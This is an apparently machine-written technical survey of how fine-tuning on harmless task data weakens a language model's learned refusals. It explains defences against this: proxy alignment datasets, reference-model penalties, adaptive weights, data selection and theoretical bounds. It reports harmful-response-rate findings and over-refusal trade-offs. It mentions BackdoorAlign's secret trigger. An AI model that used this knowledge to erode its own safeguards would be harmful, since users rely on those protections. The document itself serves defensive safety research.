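# Alignment datasets and safety-aligned reference models as stand-ins for safety during fine-tuning

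## What stands in for safety during fine-tuning, and why is a stand-in needed?

Given an input x (a question, an instruction, a document to summarise), a large language model defines a probability distribution p(y | x) over possible answers y. It produces an answer by drawing from that distribution one token, roughly a word or part of a word, at a time. Companies first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Many of their customers then adapt it to a specific task, such as summarising medical notes. This last step is called fine-tuning, and a model that behaved safely before it may behave less safely afterwards.

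Most fine-tuning is supervised. The developer collects n pairs of inputs and desired answers, the task data, and adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

If the model gives a desired answer probability 0.95, that answer adds about 0.05 to the sum. At probability 0.20, it adds about 1.61. The sum covers only the n pairs, so if the task data contain no harmful requests, the loss is the same whether the model would refuse such requests or comply with them.

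Safety training uses much the same methods with different examples. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline, in which the provider aligns a pre-trained model on an alignment dataset. The provider uses either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model towards answers that people prefer. Typical examples pair a harmful question with a safe answer, very often a refusal. Most of the research measures safety by refusals because they are easy to count. Refusing harmless requests is also a fault, called over-refusal.

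### Harmless task data and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started this line of work with their finding in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. They then fine-tuned two models for a single pass on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. This share is a harmful response rate, the fraction of harmful requests to which a judge finds the model's answer unsafe.

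The effect also appears in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples, and the rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. These figures do not mean that newer models are more fragile than Llama-2, because Guo and colleagues count every answer their judge calls unsafe, while Qi and colleagues count only those given the worst score. Guo and colleagues also train for five passes at a higher learning rate. Their Llama model lost almost 14 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which suggests harsher training than a careful developer would choose. With LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training small additions to them, the rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after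 5,000. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial rise in harmfulness in larger models too, after Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were fine-tuned on Dolly, another harmless instruction set.

How much safety a model loses depends a good deal on the task data. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune three models on a set of medical instructions. The harmful response rate rose from 4.4% to 15.3% for Llama-3, from 16.0% to 41.2% for Mistral and from 4.1% to 11.1% for Qwen2. A dataset about Singaporean culture barely changed the rates for Llama-3 and Qwen2. Medical data did more harm to a Llama model in *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026), where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 33 to 38% of harmful prompts on three benchmarks after fine-tuning on medical examination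 questions. But medical training does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that UltraMedical had become consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe.

All these percentages are less certain than their decimal places imply. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, got surprisingly different safety results from seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions can change with the choice of benchmark or judge. There is good evidence that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusal, but forecasts for a particular model and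 task are less well supported.

### From the safety objective to an average loss

Suppose a clinic downloads an open-weight chat model and fine-tunes it on medical notes. The clinic's developer knows about the results above and adds 500 refusal examples from a public dataset. Three substitutions now separate what the clinic wants from what its training run computes. The original alignment data stand in for the safety objective, a proxy alignment dataset stands in for those data, and the average loss on a finite sample stands in for the proxy.

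The safety objective is acceptable behaviour on every input the deployed model will receive. Nobody can write this as a loss, because a loss needs a list of inputs and, for each one, a target answer or at least a score. A clinic, for example, cannot list everything its staff and patients will type. The right answer also often depends on who is asking. A pharmacist and a patient in distress should get different replies to a question about the lethal dose of paracetamol.

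The company that built the chat model had the same difficulty and settled for a set of examples, the original alignment data, which leaves gaps. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning consistently did more damage in some categories (malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning) than in others, in both of their models and with every harmless dataset they tried. Thin coverage of these categories in the original alignment data would explain the pattern, but they note that an imbalance in the pre-training text would too. For the clinic, the gap might be medical privacy. If the company had few examples of people trying to find out someone else's diagnosis, the chat model may never have been reliable on such requests, and even a perfect copy of its training data would not help.

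In any case, the clinic has no copy of the alignment data, because developers seldom publish it with the weights. OLMo 2 is an exception, so researchers can use it to compare a substitute directly with the original data. Huang and colleagues wanted to track a model's loss on its own alignment data during fine-tuning, so they had to take a Llama-2-7B without safety training and align it themselves on 1,000 examples from the public dataset BeaverTails. Even a company that holds the original data may not want to reuse it. According to Huang and colleagues, repeating the alignment for every customer's fine-tuning job takes too much computation and can worsen the model's performance on the customer's task.

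So the clinic uses its 500 public examples as a proxy alignment dataset. Such datasets commonly pair harmful requests with refusals and omit requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. A parent who asks how much of a sedative is too much for a small child needs the amount and a helpline number, but the 500 examples contain only refusals. A model trained on them will likely refuse too often, which could do harm in a clinic. Theorists measure the shortfall with the safety alignment gap, which is how much worse the model predicts the original alignment data than the best possible predictor does. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory for two safety-aware ways of fine-tuning.

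Qi and colleagues ran an experiment close to the clinic's case, with Alpaca in place of the medical notes. They mixed public safety examples into the task data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmful response rate was 31.8% with no safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. The rate before fine-tuning was 5.5%, so 500 examples undid less than half of the increase. The rise between 500 and 1,000 examples is about eight answers out of 330 and may well be noise, but adding more examples of the same kind seems to have stopped helping. Qi and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the method, because the original model was aligned with RLHF and training on fixed refusals may not reach the same level. They did not test this explanation, and a mismatch in content would produce the same numbers.

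Guo and colleagues obtained a far better result from far fewer examples. After fine-tuning a model on 100 Alpaca examples, they brought its harmful response rate back to 0% by training it on only 10 safety examples. They argue that a small correction is enough because fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harmful requests largely intact and disturbs the late layers that turn it into a refusal. If they are right, the proxy does not have to teach safety from scratch, which is encouraging for the clinic. But a model that refused everything would also score 0%. Guo and colleagues found that general ability stayed mostly stable after the repair, but their tests of knowledge and reasoning contain no borderline requests, so they are a poor guide to over-refusal.

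The last substitution is the mean loss on the 500 requests that the clinic happened to take from the public dataset, which stands in for safety on the whole population of requests that the dataset samples. If none of the 500 concerns forged prescriptions, forged prescriptions have no weight in the mean. The mean can also improve while the model gets worse on some requests. Suppose that before fine-tuning the model gives each of the 500 target refusals a probability of 0.95, for an average loss of 0.051. Afterwards it gives 490 of them a probability of 0.99 and the other ten a probability of 0.20. The average loss falls to 0.042, although on those ten requests the model will now do something other than the target refusal four times out of five. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) starts from this weakness and proposes limiting the rate of such regressions instead of the mean safety loss.

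### The earlier model as a standard

A developer without the original alignment data still has the model trained on those data. The clinic can keep a frozen copy of the chat model from before fine-tuning, called the safety-aligned reference model, and require the new model to stay close to it. The reference model gives a probability to every answer on every input, including requests about forged prescriptions, so nobody has to write target answers.

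A reference model, however, records what the model did before fine-tuning, which can differ from what it should have done. Li and colleagues' Mistral model gave unsafe answers to 16% of harmful questions before fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned version that matched it perfectly would give the same unsafe answers. The reference model also provides no standard for abilities that the old model lacked. If fine-tuning makes the clinic's model much better at piecing together a patient's history from scattered notes, the old model's clumsy attempts don't show when the new one should decline.

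A developer also has to decide which part of the old model to preserve, and on which inputs. Asif and Amiri work with hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the network computes between input and output. Before fine-tuning, they identify a small set of directions in these vectors that are associated with refusal, and during fine-tuning they penalise changes along those directions. The directions stay fixed, so the standard does not drift with the model. But the penalty is averaged over the task data, so they control changes on harmless inputs and hope that this preserves behaviour on harmful ones. This worked well in their medical experiment, where the harmful response rate fell to between 4 and 5.2% and accuracy on the examination questions fell by 1.7 percentage points.

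The two kinds of stand-in can appear in one requirement. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, set out the problem as minimising the loss on the task data subject to

L(W₀ + ΔW; D_safe) ≤ L(W₀; D_safe) + ε

where W₀ stands for the weights of the safety-tuned starting model, ΔW for the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and ε for the increase in loss that the developer will tolerate. D_safe is a set of harmful prompts with refusals. The proxy alignment dataset provides the questions and the target answers, and the earlier model sets the mark that the new one has to reach. Since both sides of the inequality are averages, the ten lost refusals in the clinic's example would pass.

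### Measuring the distance between two models

We can illustrate what "close to the reference model" means with one harmful request, treating the answer as a single choice between refusing and complying. The clinic's reference model refuses with probability 0.95 and complies with probability 0.05. After fine-tuning, the model refuses with probability 0.70 and complies with probability 0.30.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two distributions give each outcome, here ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. No event's probability differs between the two models by more than this distance.

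KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions P and Q, with P supplying the weights:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, has no upper limit, and depends on their order. With the reference model as P, the example gives 0.95 log(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.30), or about 0.20. With the fine-tuned model as P, it gives about 0.32. The second figure is larger because it gives more weight to compliance, which was rare in the reference model. If the reference model had never complied, the second figure would be infinite and the first only 0.36. A developer who penalises KL divergence therefore has to choose an order, which determines how heavily new behaviour counts.

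The harmful response rate behaves differently from both. If the clinic samples answers at random from each model's distribution, the expected rate over many requests like this one rises from 5% to 30%. But Qi and colleagues tested at temperature zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token. At that setting, both of the clinic's models refuse every time in this simplified case, so the measured rate is 0% before and after fine-tuning. If the probability of refusal fell further, from 0.70 to 0.49, the rate on such requests would jump to 100%.

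## How does an alignment dataset enter the training?

Suppose the clinic's task data are 4,500 medical notes with good summaries, and its proxy alignment dataset is the 500 public refusal examples. The developer can shuffle the two sets together and fine-tune on all 5,000 examples. The developer can also weight the two losses, cap the loss on the refusals, or use the refusals only to choose which notes to train on.

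### Mixing and weighting

In a shuffled dataset, each training example comes from the proxy with probability r, the mixing ratio. For the clinic, r = 500/5,000 = 0.1. The expected loss is

(1 − r) L_task + r L_proxy

where L_task and L_proxy are the average cross-entropy losses on the two sets. Dividing by 1 − r does not change which model has the lowest loss, and it gives

L_task + λ L_proxy, with λ = r/(1 − r)

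The penalty weight λ is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 at r = 0.1 and 1 at r = 0.5. After simple shuffling, λ is the number of proxy examples per task example, here 500/4,500.

If the loss is a weighted sum, the developer can choose λ regardless of the sizes of the two sets. To reach λ = 1 by mixing the two sets, the clinic would have to repeat every refusal nine times for each pass through the notes. A weighted sum avoids the repetition, but the 500 refusals still carry half of the total weight, so the model may memorise them either way.

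The formula for λ is based on the number of answers. Many training programs instead average the loss over tokens, which gives long answers more weight. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens and a summary has 300. The refusals then make up 10% of the clinic's examples but only 1.1% of its tokens, and the effective λ drops from 1/9 to 1/90. Two developers who both report r = 0.1 may therefore give their proxies very different weights.

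Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) write four published defences as the same weighted sum in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. One is plain mixing, which goes back to 2023. The other three change the safety examples or their timing. Lisa alternates between the alignment and fine-tuning datasets every few steps. BackdoorAlign adds a secret trigger to the safety prompts, and the provider later adds the same trigger to users' prompts. DeepAlign trains the model to refuse even after the opening words of a harmful answer.

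In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mix with LoRA. To make the examples, they took 2,000 questions from a dataset in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn them into instructions and write safe responses, most of them refusals. Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. In this mix, 500 examples correspond to a λ of only 0.025. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

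Bianchi and colleagues started with base models that had no earlier safety training, so they were teaching refusal, while the clinic wants to keep refusal that its model has already learned. Their result is therefore weak evidence that 500 examples can preserve more thorough safety training. In Qi and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 500 examples fell well short of doing so.

Adding more safety examples also led to over-refusal. With 2,000 of them, the model responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. The benchmarks had not revealed this because they contain few such questions. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few harmless examples that sound dangerous. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, also complied more often with harmful instructions,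 such as to write a guide to breaking into one, than models trained on examples phrased as instructions.

### The model that minimises the combined loss

To see what a given λ achieves, consider an idealised model that can choose its answer distribution separately for each input. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, D_f(x) is the frequency of input x in the task data and μ_f(y|x) is the distribution of answers to it there. D̂(x) and μ̂(y|x) are the same quantities for the proxy. The combined loss is then

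−Σₓ Σᵧ [D_f(x) μ_f(y|x) + λ D̂(x) μ̂(y|x)] log P(y|x)

Call the expression in square brackets w(x, y). Since the model can treat each input separately, we can minimise the loss one input at a time, on the condition that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier ν for this condition, setting the derivative with respect to P(y|x) to zero gives −w(x, y)/P(y|x) + ν = 0, so P(y|x) = w(x, y)/ν. Summing over all answers gives ν = D_f(x) + λD̂(x), and therefore

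P(y|x) = [D_f(x) μ_f(y|x) + λ D̂(x) μ̂(y|x)] / [D_f(x) + λ D̂(x)]

This is a minimum because −log is convex. For each input, the best model's answer distribution is a weighted average of the answer distributions in the two sets. Each set's weight is proportional to how common the input is in that set, with the proxy's weight multiplied by λ.

In the clinic's task data, staff ask questions such as "What was Anna Berg diagnosed with?" and usually get an answer, so the refusal rate is 5%. In the proxy, strangers send the same words, and the refusal rate is 95%. If the message is equally common in both sets, then at r = 0.1 the best model refuses with probability (0.05 + 0.95/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 0.14. At r = 0.5 it refuses half the time. Neither rate is useful to the clinic, because the model refuses a doctor who needs the diagnosis as often as a stranger who should not have it. Changing r changes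 the rate for both. The model can only treat them differently if the input contains more information, such as a line stating who has logged in.

The result depends heavily on where an input occurs. With the same 5% and 95% refusal rates, the formula gives:

| Where the input occurs | Refusal at r = 0.1 | Refusal at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 5% | 5% |
| Both, equally common | 14% | 50% |
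| Both, ten times as common in the proxy | 52% | 87% |
| Proxy only | 95% | 95% |
| Neither | not determined | not determined |

For an input that occurs only in the proxy, λ cancels out of the formula, so the model keeps the proxy's 95% refusal rate at any positive λ. It also keeps the proxy's mistakes. If the question about a child's sedative appears only in the proxy, with a refusal as its target, the best model refuses it however small λ is, and the developer would have to correct the example to change that.

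For an input in neither set, both terms are zero and every answer gives the same loss. Most harmful requests to a deployed model will be of this kind, since people rarely word a request exactly as a dataset does. A real network uses the same weights for all inputs, so training on some of them changes its behaviour on others, and its response to a new request depends on how it generalises. Refusals can spread too far, as in the weeds question, and compliance can spread to harmful requests, as in the loss of refusals after training on Alpaca. In a real network, λ matters for these inputs too, because it affects how strongly each dataset influences the shared weights, but the formula cannot predict the outcome.

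### Problems with a fixed weight

Zhang and colleagues object that a fixed weight is unstable across tasks and over long training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of task with different weights and looked for the range in which the model learned the task without losing much safety. The range was fairly wide for code and narrow for mathematics, and some tasks' ranges barely overlapped. Their account is confusing because the weight multiplies the safety loss in their formula, but they describe safety as falling when the weight rises. The ranges differ between tasks whichever version is correct, so the clinic can't safely copy its λ from a paper about code.

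They also found that mixing became less effective as training went on. The starting model had a harmful response rate of 1.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on SQL, a language for database queries, raised it to 28.5% after five passes through the data and 45.0% after 20. Mixing in safety examples lowered these rates to 20.0% and 38.5%. DeepAlign had the lowest rates of the four defences on this task, but they still rose from 10.8% to 25.0%. In the idealised model, longer training would only bring the answers closer to the formula. But the harmful requests in the test were probably not among the safety examples, so a real model could fit those examples better with every pass and still become less safe on the test.

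Zhang and colleagues explain the decline by comparing gradients, the directions in which changing the weights increases each loss fastest. They found that the task and safety gradients pointed in partly opposite directions most of the time, even for harmless mathematics and code. Adding a weighted safety loss offsets some of this conflict, but the combined update can still contain a part that damages safety.

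Zhang and colleagues' remedy, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), computes a safety gradient at each step from a single example, a request to bypass safety checks paired with a refusal. If the task update conflicts with this gradient, SPF removes the part of the update that lies along the gradient's main directions, of which about ten are enough. After five passes on SQL, the harmful response rate was 0% for Llama and 4.2% for Mistral, compared with 28.5% and 34.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama did almost as well on the tasks with SPF, scoring 0.980 instead of 0.983 on SQL and 84.7% instead of 84.9% in mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues added harmful examples to the mathematics data, SPF kept the harmful response rate at 0%, whereas mixing in 1,000 safety examples left it at 29.4%.

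Mistral's harmful response rate fell from 23.6% before any fine-tuning to 1.8% after SPF on mathematics, which is surprising for a method meant only to preserve safety. Zhang and colleagues point out that SPF keeps task updates that happen to improve safety, which may explain the drop. However, a model that had become more inclined to refuse in general would produce similar figures, and they report no test of over-refusal. They also did not compare SPF with a penalty weight that adapts during training, another way to avoid a fixed one.

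### A threshold instead of a weight

With an adaptive weight, the developer chooses the result and lets the training find λ. The clinic would minimise L_task subject to L_proxy ≤ ε, where ε is the highest loss on the refusals that it will accept. The usual method alternates between updating the model on L_task + λ L_proxy and updating λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (L_proxy − ε))

where η is a small step size. The weight rises while the proxy loss is above the threshold and falls when it is below. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses this method for a related problem, repairing the side effects of vectors that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. A fixed combination of losses would have needed hand-tuning for every vector, whereas the adaptive version needs only the tolerances in advance.

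Suppose Anna Berg's message is the only input in both datasets and the threshold ε is 0.25. At λ = 1/9, the best model refuses 14% of the time and its proxy loss is about 1.88. With η = 0.1, the next update raises λ from 0.11 to 0.27. λ keeps rising until it reaches about 8, where the model refuses 85% of the time and just meets the threshold. The doctor then also gets a refusal 85% of the time, so the adaptive weight enforces the clinic's threshold but doesn't resolve the conflict between the two datasets. The proxy itself refuses only 95% of the time, so even a perfect copy of it has a loss of 0.20. No model could meet a threshold lower than that, and λ would rise without limit.

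The method's guarantees are weaker for a real network. In theory, the developer should fully retrain the model for each new value of λ, but that takes far too much compute. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) instead take a small number of gradient steps between updates to λ, as is standard. They note that a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so even the best λ may not lead to a solution of the original problem. They add a quadratic penalty for violations, which gives better guarantees, and use a separate multiplier for each example instead of one for the average.

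The weight λ can also oscillate. If it keeps rising before the model has adapted, it may overshoot, then fall too far and start again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem in RLHF by changing how both the model and the multipliers are updated. It proves that the new method converges to an optimal solution in an idealised setting, where the algorithm adjusts the answer distribution directly instead of a network's weights.

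*Beyond Average Safety* computes the weight afresh at every step, which leaves no running multiplier to oscillate. If g is a measure of the safety constraint that is zero or negative when the model meets it, the weight is

λ* = max(0, (κg − ∇g·∇L_task)/‖∇g‖²)

where ∇ denotes a gradient and κ controls how quickly training may approach the limit. When the ordinary task update already respects the limit, λ* is zero and the update stays as it is. Otherwise λ* produces the smallest correction that respects it. The guarantee holds for exact gradients, but training estimates them from small batches, so the method can include a safety margin to absorb some of the error. The main experiments fine-tune on 1,000 examples of which half are harmful. This is a much harsher test than the clinic's notes, and success there does not show how much the method would help with harmless data.

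### Using the dataset to select task examples

The clinic could also keep the proxy out of the final training and use it to decide which task examples to keep. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, do this with two nested problems:

Lower level: θ*(ω) = argmin_θ (1/N) Σ σᵢ(ω) ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

Upper level: min_ω (1/M) Σ ℓ(θ*(ω); sⱼ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and θ is the model's weights. The zᵢ are the N task examples, and the sⱼ are the M examples of a "safe dataset". Task example i has a weight σᵢ(ω), which depends on adjustable numbers ω. The lower level fits the model to the weighted task data. The upper level adjusts ω so that the fitted model also has a low loss on the safe dataset.

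An exact solution would mean retraining the model after every change to the task examples' weights, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. They make two copies of a safety-aligned model and train one on the safe dataset and the weighted task data together, and the other on the weighted task data alone. If the first copy has a higher loss on a task example than the second, fitting the safe dataset has probably made that example harder to fit, so the algorithm lowers its weight. It raises the weight if the first copy's loss is lower. Shen and colleagues then rank the task examples by weight and fine-tune the safety-aligned model on a chosen share from the top.

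To save memory, the experiments leave out the second copy, on the assumption that its loss would have been close to zero. An example's weight then falls in proportion to the first copy's loss. This signal is cruder because a harmless example can have a high loss simply because it is difficult, so the clinic could lose some of its notes on rare diseases.

In the main experiments, the task data consisted of 90,000 ordinary instructions from the SlimOrca dataset and 22,000 potentially unsafe examples, and SEAL kept 80% of the total. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on everything, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. On the harmful instructions collected by Qi and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 69.3% with SEAL, 56.3% with random selection of the same share, and 64.5% with safety examples added using Bianchi and colleagues' method. Combining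 SEAL with added safety examples raised the win rate to 77.3%. On Merlinite-7B, safety examples alone did slightly better than SEAL alone, at 62.9% against 61.5%. Win rates measure only which answers GPT-4 preferred, so both models in a comparison could still give a high share of unsafe answers.

Part of SEAL's benefit may come from training on less data. When Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the examples for Merlinite-7B, random selection improved the safety win rate by 15.2 points, about the same as SEAL with a selector trained on a smaller model (14.5 points). When they kept 80%, SEAL improved it by 15.7 and 19.1 points with two selectors, compared with 5.0 for random selection. So the ranking seems to find harmful examples when most of the data are kept. But even the selector that needed less compute took 14 hours to train, nearly as long as the 16 hours of fine-tuning on the full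 dataset.

The clinic has less reason to use SEAL, because its notes contain no harmful examples to remove. In a test with harmless task data and Llama-2-7b-Chat, SEAL's win rate on the harmful instructions was 52.6%, below the 53.5% for random selection.

SEAL also depends on what its safe dataset covers, because the upper level measures only the loss on that dataset. A low loss on the datasets it used is poor evidence that a model is safe. In the main experiments, the safe dataset was another 112,000 SlimOrca examples, which are ordinary instructions rather than a collection of refusals. The selector could find the unsafe examples because they conflicted with the ordinary ones, but it might have missed harmful advice written in the style of a SlimOrca answer. In the test with harmless data, the safe dataset was a cleaned version of Alpaca, and Qi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning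 on the original version weakened refusals.

If the clinic used its 500 refusals as the safe dataset, the selector might lower the rank of notes that state a correct dose of a sedative, because the dataset pairs questions about sedative doses with refusals. If none of the refusals concerned medical privacy, the dataset would provide no particular basis for lowering the rank of notes that teach the model to reveal a diagnosis.

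## What does theory guarantee when the dataset is only a substitute?

The clinic wants to know how far its fine-tuned model has moved from the data that first made it safe. It has never seen that data, but it can measure how well the model predicts the 500 refusals. Chen and colleagues prove four theorems about this problem. Two apply when a developer adds a proxy alignment dataset with penalty weight λ, and two apply when the developer keeps the new weights close to those of the safety-aligned reference model. For each method, one theorem bounds the loss of safety and the other bounds the loss of performance on the new task.

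### The safety alignment gap and the capability gap

Let L_orig(P), L_proxy(P) and L_task(P) be the average cross-entropy losses of a model P on the original alignment data, the proxy and the task data. These averages are over the populations the datasets are drawn from, so the theorems have no sample-size term. As before, D̂ and μ̂ describe the proxy's inputs and answers, and D_f and μ_f describe those of the task data. D_s and μ_s describe those of the original alignment data.

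The safety alignment gap is

G_s(P) = L_orig(P) − L_orig(μ_s)

Here L_orig(μ_s) is the loss of a predictor that knows exactly how often each answer follows each input in the original data. No predictor can have a lower loss, so the gap is never negative. It equals the KL divergence KL(μ_s(x)‖P(x)), averaged over the original inputs. The capability gap is the same quantity for the task data:

G_f(P) = L_task(P) − L_task(μ_f)

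Both gaps measure how well a model predicts text. Suppose the original data always refuse with "I can't help with that" and the fine-tuned model always refuses with "I won't assist with this". The model is as safe as before, but its gap on these requests is infinite. A gap of zero means the model reproduces all the original answers, including any bad ones.

### From the proxy to the original data

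Theorem 1 concerns the model P that minimises L_task + λ L_proxy. Chen and colleagues write its safety alignment gap as the sum of three differences:

G_s(P) = [L_orig(P) − L_proxy(P)] + [L_proxy(P) − L_proxy(μ̂)] + [L_proxy(μ̂) − L_orig(μ_s)]

The added terms cancel, so the equation holds for any model. The proof then bounds each difference separately, assuming |log P(y|x)| never exceeds some number C.

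The difference L_proxy(P) − L_proxy(μ̂) shows how much worse the model predicts the proxy's answers than a perfect copy of the proxy would. It arises because the model also has to fit the task data. Since P minimises the combined loss, its combined loss is no higher than that of the perfect copy:

L_task(P) + λ L_proxy(P) ≤ L_task(μ̂) + λ L_proxy(μ̂)

Rearranging gives

L_proxy(P) − L_proxy(μ̂) ≤ [L_task(μ̂) − L_task(P)]/λ ≤ 2C/λ

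The difference L_orig(P) − L_proxy(P) compares one model's average losses on two datasets. No single answer can have a loss above C, so the difference between the datasets limits how far the two averages can differ. Chen and colleagues bound the gap by C times the summed absolute difference between the datasets, which they split into a part for inputs and a part for answers. Total variation distance (TV) is half of such a sum, so the bound is 2C·TV(D̂, D_s) + 2C·E[TV(μ_s, μ̂)], where E is the average over the original inputs.

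That leaves L_proxy(μ̂) − L_orig(μ_s), which compares the lowest possible losses on the two datasets. The proof first moves μ̂ from the proxy to the original data, which costs the same two TV terms again. The remainder, L_orig(μ̂) − L_orig(μ_s), is the safety alignment gap of a perfect copy of the proxy, or E[KL(μ_s‖μ̂)]. Adding everything up gives

G_s(P) ≤ 2C/λ + 4C·TV(D̂, D_s) + 4C·E[TV(μ_s, μ̂)] + E[KL(μ_s‖μ̂)]

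Chen and colleagues state the theorem in O notation, which leaves out the constants. The constants here come from the steps of their proof.

In the clinic example, the 1/λ term reflects the pull of the medical notes and shrinks as the refusals get more weight. The input term reflects requests that are more common in one dataset than in the other, such as those about forged prescriptions, and the answer terms reflect different replies to the same request. Raising λ shrinks only the 1/λ term, so putting more weight on a poor proxy cannot bring the bound to zero.

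The parent's question about a sedative shows how the two measures of answer mismatch differ. Suppose the original data give the amount and a helpline number 60% of the time and refuse otherwise, while the proxy refuses 99% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.59 and the KL divergence is 2.1. If the proxy refuses 99.9% of the time, the total variation distance hardly changes, but the KL divergence rises to 3.5, and it becomes infinite if the proxy always refuses. The theorem uses the KL divergence with the original distribution first, so the penalty is large when the proxy leaves out answers the original data contain. Over-refusal can therefore widen the safety alignment gap, provided the original data include good answers to such questions.

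The answer terms also require a value of μ̂ for every original input, including those missing from the proxy. If none of the 500 refusals is about forged prescriptions, the clinic would have to know how the dataset's creators would have answered a request about them.

### How much the bound guarantees

Chen and colleagues do not calculate numerical values for their bound, but its constants imply that it guarantees little at ordinary weights. The gap cannot exceed C, because no answer has a loss above C and the lowest possible loss is not negative, so a bound above C rules nothing out. With a perfect proxy, all the mismatch terms vanish and the bound is 2C/λ, which is below C only if λ is greater than 2, or r is greater than two thirds. To reach that, the clinic would need more than 9,000 refusals to go with its 4,500 notes. Chen and colleagues plot the trade-off for values of λ from 0.1 to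 0.9, where the bound for a perfect proxy falls from 20C to 2.2C.

A tighter version of the same proof halves these constants. The loss −log P lies between 0 and C, so two losses can differ by at most C, while the proof allows 2C. For the same reason, switching from one dataset to another changes the loss by at most C times the total variation distance between them. With a perfect proxy, the bound is then informative when λ exceeds 1, which is still outside the plotted range.

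Large weights can be practical. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used λ = 10 when they fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text and replayed its earlier training data. The model learned the new material and forgot little. But they were preserving general text prediction, and a clinic that weights refusals ten times as heavily as its notes runs a greater risk of over-refusal.

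The idealised model, whose answers are a weighted average of those in the two datasets, has a much better guarantee. With a perfect proxy, it gives every original answer at least its original probability multiplied by the proxy's weight in the average, so the gap on input x is at most log(1 + D_f(x)/(λD_s(x))). Because the logarithm is concave, the average gap over all original inputs is at most log(1 + 1/λ) = log(1/r). This limit does not depend on C. The table compares the three limits for a perfect proxy.

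| r | λ | Limit from the published proof | Limit with halved constants | Limit for the idealised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 18C | 9C | 2.30 |
| 0.47 | 0.9 | 2.2C | 1.1C | 0.75 |
| 0.67 | 2 | C | 0.5C | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.22C | 0.11C | 0.11 |

C is large for a language model because the loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that this loss can be arbitrarily large and limits it by smoothing, which mixes the model's predictions with a small share α of a uniform distribution over all V tokens. The loss on each token is then at most log(V/α). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and α = 1%, that is about 15 per token, so C is about 450 for a 30-token refusal. If the limit has to hold for every possible 30-token answer, C can't be lower than 311, because the probabilities of the 32,000³⁰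 possible answers add up to 1.

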